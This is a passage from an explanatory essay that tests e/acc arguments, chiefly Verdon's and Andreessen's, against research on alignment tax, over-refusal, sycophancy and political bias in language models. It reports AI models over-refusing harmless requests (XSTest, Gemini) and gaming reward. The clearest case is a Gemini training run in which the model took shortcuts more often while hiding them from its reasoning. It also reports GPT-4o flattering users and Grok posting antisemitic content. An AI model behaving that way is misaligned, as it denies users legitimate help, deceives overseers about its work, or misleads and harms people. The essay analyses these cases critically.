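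He explained the danger with an idea from quantum computing. Quantum computers are fragile, so engineers spread each piece of information over many components to keep a fault in one from destroying it. Verdon wants control of AI to be spread out in the same way. He pointed to OpenAI, where a few board members had nearly brought down the company the month before.

His main safeguard is open models that are only slightly behind the leading companies' models, so that students and hobbyists can use, study and improve them. He also wants a "separation of AI and state". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. In the 2026 interview, he told Hsu's colleague John Greer that the First Amendment should cover "synthetic speech" and that a new Second Amendment should protect people's access to computing power for AI. He said that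 not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but the gap in computing power should be smaller. He cited Fable as a warning of what happens otherwise, accusing Anthropic of sabotaging knowledge of machine learning to protect itself.

This is Verdon's best argument, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics or a theory of how models think. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made much the same point about Fable. Howard said Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Refusing openly is more honest than refusing covertly, but it doesn't reduce that imbalance.

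But open models also spread dangerous abilities. Verdon answers that defenders with better AI can protect computer systems and even biological ones. That may work for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days, but vaccinating a population takes far longer. He is also less wary of the state than his slogan suggests. He told Hsu that he was aligned with the Trump administration and thought its AI policy was good so far, though later in the same interview he said governments were the last people he would want in charge of AI.

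### What physics leaves open

Asked about the movement's principles, Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamic adaptation produced humanity, and that "that process is good and we should keep it going". Physics may explain how the process works, but it doesn't show that the process is good. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, called this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. According to the contributor, e/acc supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless.

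Verdon said something similar when Fridman questioned whether an equation should guide civilization. He answered that people can't disobey gravity, whether or not they believe in it, and that e/acc is "just trying to point out what is". But the law of gravity doesn't determine what people should do, and understanding it helps them build things like stairs to avoid dangerous falls.

By 2026 Verdon was openly deriving morality from physics. He told Hsu that the energy a civilization captures is an objective measure of its progress, while suffering is "not even an objective thing". But a quantity can be easy to measure and still be the wrong thing to maximize. On this measure, a dictatorship that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would rank above a free society that used less power. Verdon expects dictatorships to stagnate, so he doubts the case would arise. Yet when Hsu asked him to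 imagine a world government running a single AI, he said "I would rather die than let that outcome happen", and that such control is "no way to live". He seems to value liberty for its own sake. That is a better reason to defend free speech than thermodynamics, and many of his opponents share it.

### Where Verdon and Andreessen part

In early March 2023, Andreessen and Verdon took part in a live audio discussion on Twitter. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a hand-typed and perhaps inexact transcript, Andreessen calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and Verdon approves his summary of the movement's beliefs. Andreessen later named both e/acc founders among his "patron saints". In the transcript, he describes users hunting for prompts that would make a model "tell the truth or do whatever you actually want to do", and Verdon tells developers to "stop neutering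 your models".

That seems to be the closest Verdon came to calling models "lobotomized," as Andreessen did. The word doesn't appear in that record or in the Fridman and Hsu interviews, and no reliable source attributes it to him or to @bayeslord. In the discussion, he mentioned RLHF as a reason to give many people access to models, since developers need feedback from users to improve them, and he didn't attack it.

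Andreessen and Verdon differ over whose freedom is at stake. Andreessen thinks AI is no more alive than a toaster, so he defends the people who build and use it. On that view, a model that refuses a lawful request is a faulty tool. Verdon proposes that models have free speech of their own, which would presumably let them refuse their owners. But he also wants everyone to own and control a personal AI as an extension of themselves, and he doesn't explain who should prevail when the owner and the model disagree.

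Verdon's case is easier to defend if the freedom belongs to the listeners. He told Hsu that today's models are "stateless machines" with little or no interest in their own survival, which makes them unlikely candidates for rights. He does think the question of machine consciousness is becoming serious. But people can benefit from hearing what an unrestricted model produces whether or not it has rights, and American courts recognize a right to receive ideas. This version of his argument is close to Andreessen's position.

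Verdon has also softened on regulation, though less than he suggests. He said in 2026 that he used to favour pure decentralization and now saw a need for some balance. But he had already told Fridman in 2023 that the best arrangement lies somewhere in the middle, and that e/acc pushed hard in one direction to counter the prevailing view. In 2026 he added a rough idea of what a good rule would look like. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should send few instructions back down, much as the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some AI regulation of that kind, but for the time being he wanted none.

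## What the evidence shows about tuning, ability and truthfulness

If Verdon is right that restricting speech restricts thought, a model trained to avoid some answers should get worse at other tasks. Developers call such losses the alignment tax, and they were looking for them before ChatGPT existed.

### Early measurements of the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 with RLHF to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The tuned model did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the RLHF stage removed most of the loss, although the model still trailed GPT-3 in reading and translation. Even so, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of an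 untuned GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion weights and found that its effect on ability depended on the model's size. The small models became much worse at a wide range of language tests. The two largest did better than before on questions with no worked examples, and about as well as before when given a few.

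OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others, but there was no general loss.

All three studies measured the effect of RLHF as a whole, including the part that makes a model helpful. A gain from the rest of the training could have hidden a loss from refusal training.

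### Reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested the effect of refusal training alone. They took a model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one set, SafeChain, the refusals came with long reasoning, while in the other, DirectRefusal, they came immediately after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The reasoning score below is the average of two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

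| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

This is the best evidence for the "lobotomy" charge. DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. The training was crude, though. It repeated the same thousand refusals five times with no mathematics or science mixed in, which probably taught the model to stop thinking early whatever the question. With a different reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only one point, but it also improved safety much less.

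Later work has tried to avoid the cost. One method that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning together and correct the safety step whenever the two conflict. Let s be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If s · r is negative, the safety step would damage reasoning, so they replace it with

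s − (s · r / |r|²) × r

Suppose r is (1, 0) and the safety step s is (−1, 2). Then s · r is −1, and the corrected step is (0, 2), which keeps only the part of the safety step that doesn't harm reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. They found better safety and fewer needless refusals than with earlier methods, without a loss of general reasoning. The mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training mix, so skills left out of the mix could still suffer.

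Researchers disagree about how general the tax is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds no basis for assuming the loss is unavoidable and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The results for GPT-4 and SAVeR² better support the later survey's view. Studies of open models without refusal training have also mostly found general abilities similar to those of the ordinary versions.

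### What Moonshot gave up on purpose

In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. All three are safety-tuned, so tuning doesn't stop a model from leading the field. But the companies with the most computing power and the best researchers also do the most safety work, and their models might have scored higher without it. To find out, someone would have to compare a model with an otherwise identical one that had no restrictions.

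Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made such a comparison for one skill. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights and could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%.

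The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about one in ten of the tasks that the uncut version could do. Comparing the released model with K3 would hide this drop, because the new model had much more training of every kind. Rewording a question can get around a refusal, but it won't help here because the model never learned the material. People who test systems for weaknesses need the same skills as attackers, so the cuts affect them too.

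The released model is still strong at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. We would need the uncut version's score to tell whether the cuts lowered the result. The cuts did little to keep hacking skills from the public, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test.

### Needless refusals and lost variety

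Users notice over-refusal far more readily than a small drop in algebra scores. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest, a test with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard system prompt and 14% without it, so much of the over-refusal came from a paragraph of instructions that anyone running the model could delete.

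Newer models refuse harmless requests less often. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused 0.02% of a set of such requests, down from 0.15% for Sonnet 4. But a test of the model alone does not detect refusals by separate filters, like the one that blocked the question about mitochondria.

Every such measurement also depends on somebody's view of what is harmless. Huang and colleagues illustrated their results with a request for the Spanish equivalent of "the f word", which they treated as malicious. Most translators would disagree, and would see a model that refused the request as over-refusing, while Huang and colleagues would count it as safer. No benchmark can settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

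Tuning also makes models' answers less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with training on example answers alone. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar requests better, but their answers to any one request were much more alike. This happens because RLHF trains a model to give the highest-scoring kind of answer nearly every time, even when it scores only slightly higher than the others.

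Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Import AI 422*, Clark described a study in which Meta researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values. People's choices varied widely, even within the United States, but all 21 models in the study leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Collecting answers from several models did not restore the variety, but asking one model for four answers with diverse values did. The models could therefore express other values, even though they didn't by default.

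This supports Verdon's worry about variance better than anything he cites, and it weakens the reply that a dissatisfied user can always switch to a competitor. It gives less support to his case against safety rules, because the study did not separate the effects of tuning from those of the training text, and RLHF would narrow a model's style even if its raters had no rules about harm.

### Confidence and flattery

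Early results on truthfulness favoured tuning. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into popular errors. When working from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. More recently, Moonshot found that false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. The announcement on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing power used for training after the base model.

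Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is where tuning did clear damage. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 54 right. That is perfect calibration, since 54 is 90% of 60. It answers another 40 with 70% confidence but gets only 20 right, so its confidence there is 20 points too high. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives the calibration error:

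0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 points

In the GPT-4 report, calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.7 points for the base model and 7.4 points after tuning. The model was about as capable as before, but its internal probabilities, which most users never see, were a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that tuned models were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words, so tuning had left some information about the reliability of their answers intact.

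Human ratings can also reward falsehood directly. Suppose a user insists that people use only 10% of their brains, and one answer politely agrees while another corrects them. If raters share the mistake, or prefer the more pleasant answer, the reward model gives agreement the higher score and the chat model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested an Anthropic reward model on common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written answer endorsing the user's error above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher almost half the time.

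In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, then withdrew it within days after users showed it praising terrible ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The critics are right that tuning can make a model less truthful, but in this case the pressure came from users' ratings rather than from a trust-and-safety team.

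### A penalty on written reasoning

Google came closest to a direct test of Verdon's claim about speech and thought when it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any product, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

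Verdon would predict that punishing a model for talking about shortcuts would make it think about them less. This model talked about shortcuts less but took them more often. One small run can't show that restrictions never affect a model's thinking, though, and the refusal training in *Safety Tax* evidently did damage reasoning.

The result does support the narrower complaint that penalizing what a model writes can make it less honest about what it is doing. Safety researchers share this complaint. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) objected to similar accidents at Anthropic. It warned that misleading reasoning could lead developers to take bad behaviour for an honest mistake, and that later models could inherit the habit of misleading.

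### Political slant

Some evidence supports Andreessen here. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models tuned with human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (David Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre. Five base models scored near the centre, but their answers were so incoherent that Rozado considered that result inconclusive.

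A model can lean this way without anyone intending it. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and these models also leaned left. The datasets may have contained a slant that their makers overlooked.

The companies began publishing their own measurements of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to politically charged, and scored the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help from opposite political sides,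 and had a Claude model judge whether the two answers were equally good. The judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

These tests measure fairness between two sides rather than truth, and each company did well on questions it had chosen itself. Results were less favorable in an independent study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, though asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

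The clearest case of political censorship comes from China. NIST, the American standards agency, scored models on how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It found Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so a test only in English could easily have missed the censorship.

### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

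In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of historical figures and got black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, a female pope and America's founders as people of colour. Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of a footballer may not want only one ethnicity. But it had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable". Google began restoring the feature only in late August,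 with a new image model.

Andreessen, who called such bias "100% intentional", is right that someone at Google decided the pictures should be diverse. The resulting errors consistently leaned in one political direction, as the critics' case on truthfulness requires. But it is hard to believe that Google wanted pictures of black Nazis, which offended nearly everyone and led it to suspend the feature for six months. Google's explanation fits the facts better, though it doesn't excuse the company for failing to test obvious historical requests before release.

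xAI, Elon Musk's company, made a comparable mistake in the other direction. In early July 2025 it changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on X, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

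xAI later blamed a wider set of instructions, active for 16 hours, that told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Some of those posts were extremist, and Grok copied them. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault. Loosening the rules didn't uncover a more truthful model underneath. But the episode doesn't prove that a model with fewer restrictions will turn antisemitic, because an order to be engaging and match the tone is itself a form of control. Outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had been publishing Grok's main instructions since May, but they learned of the others only when the company listed them in its apology.
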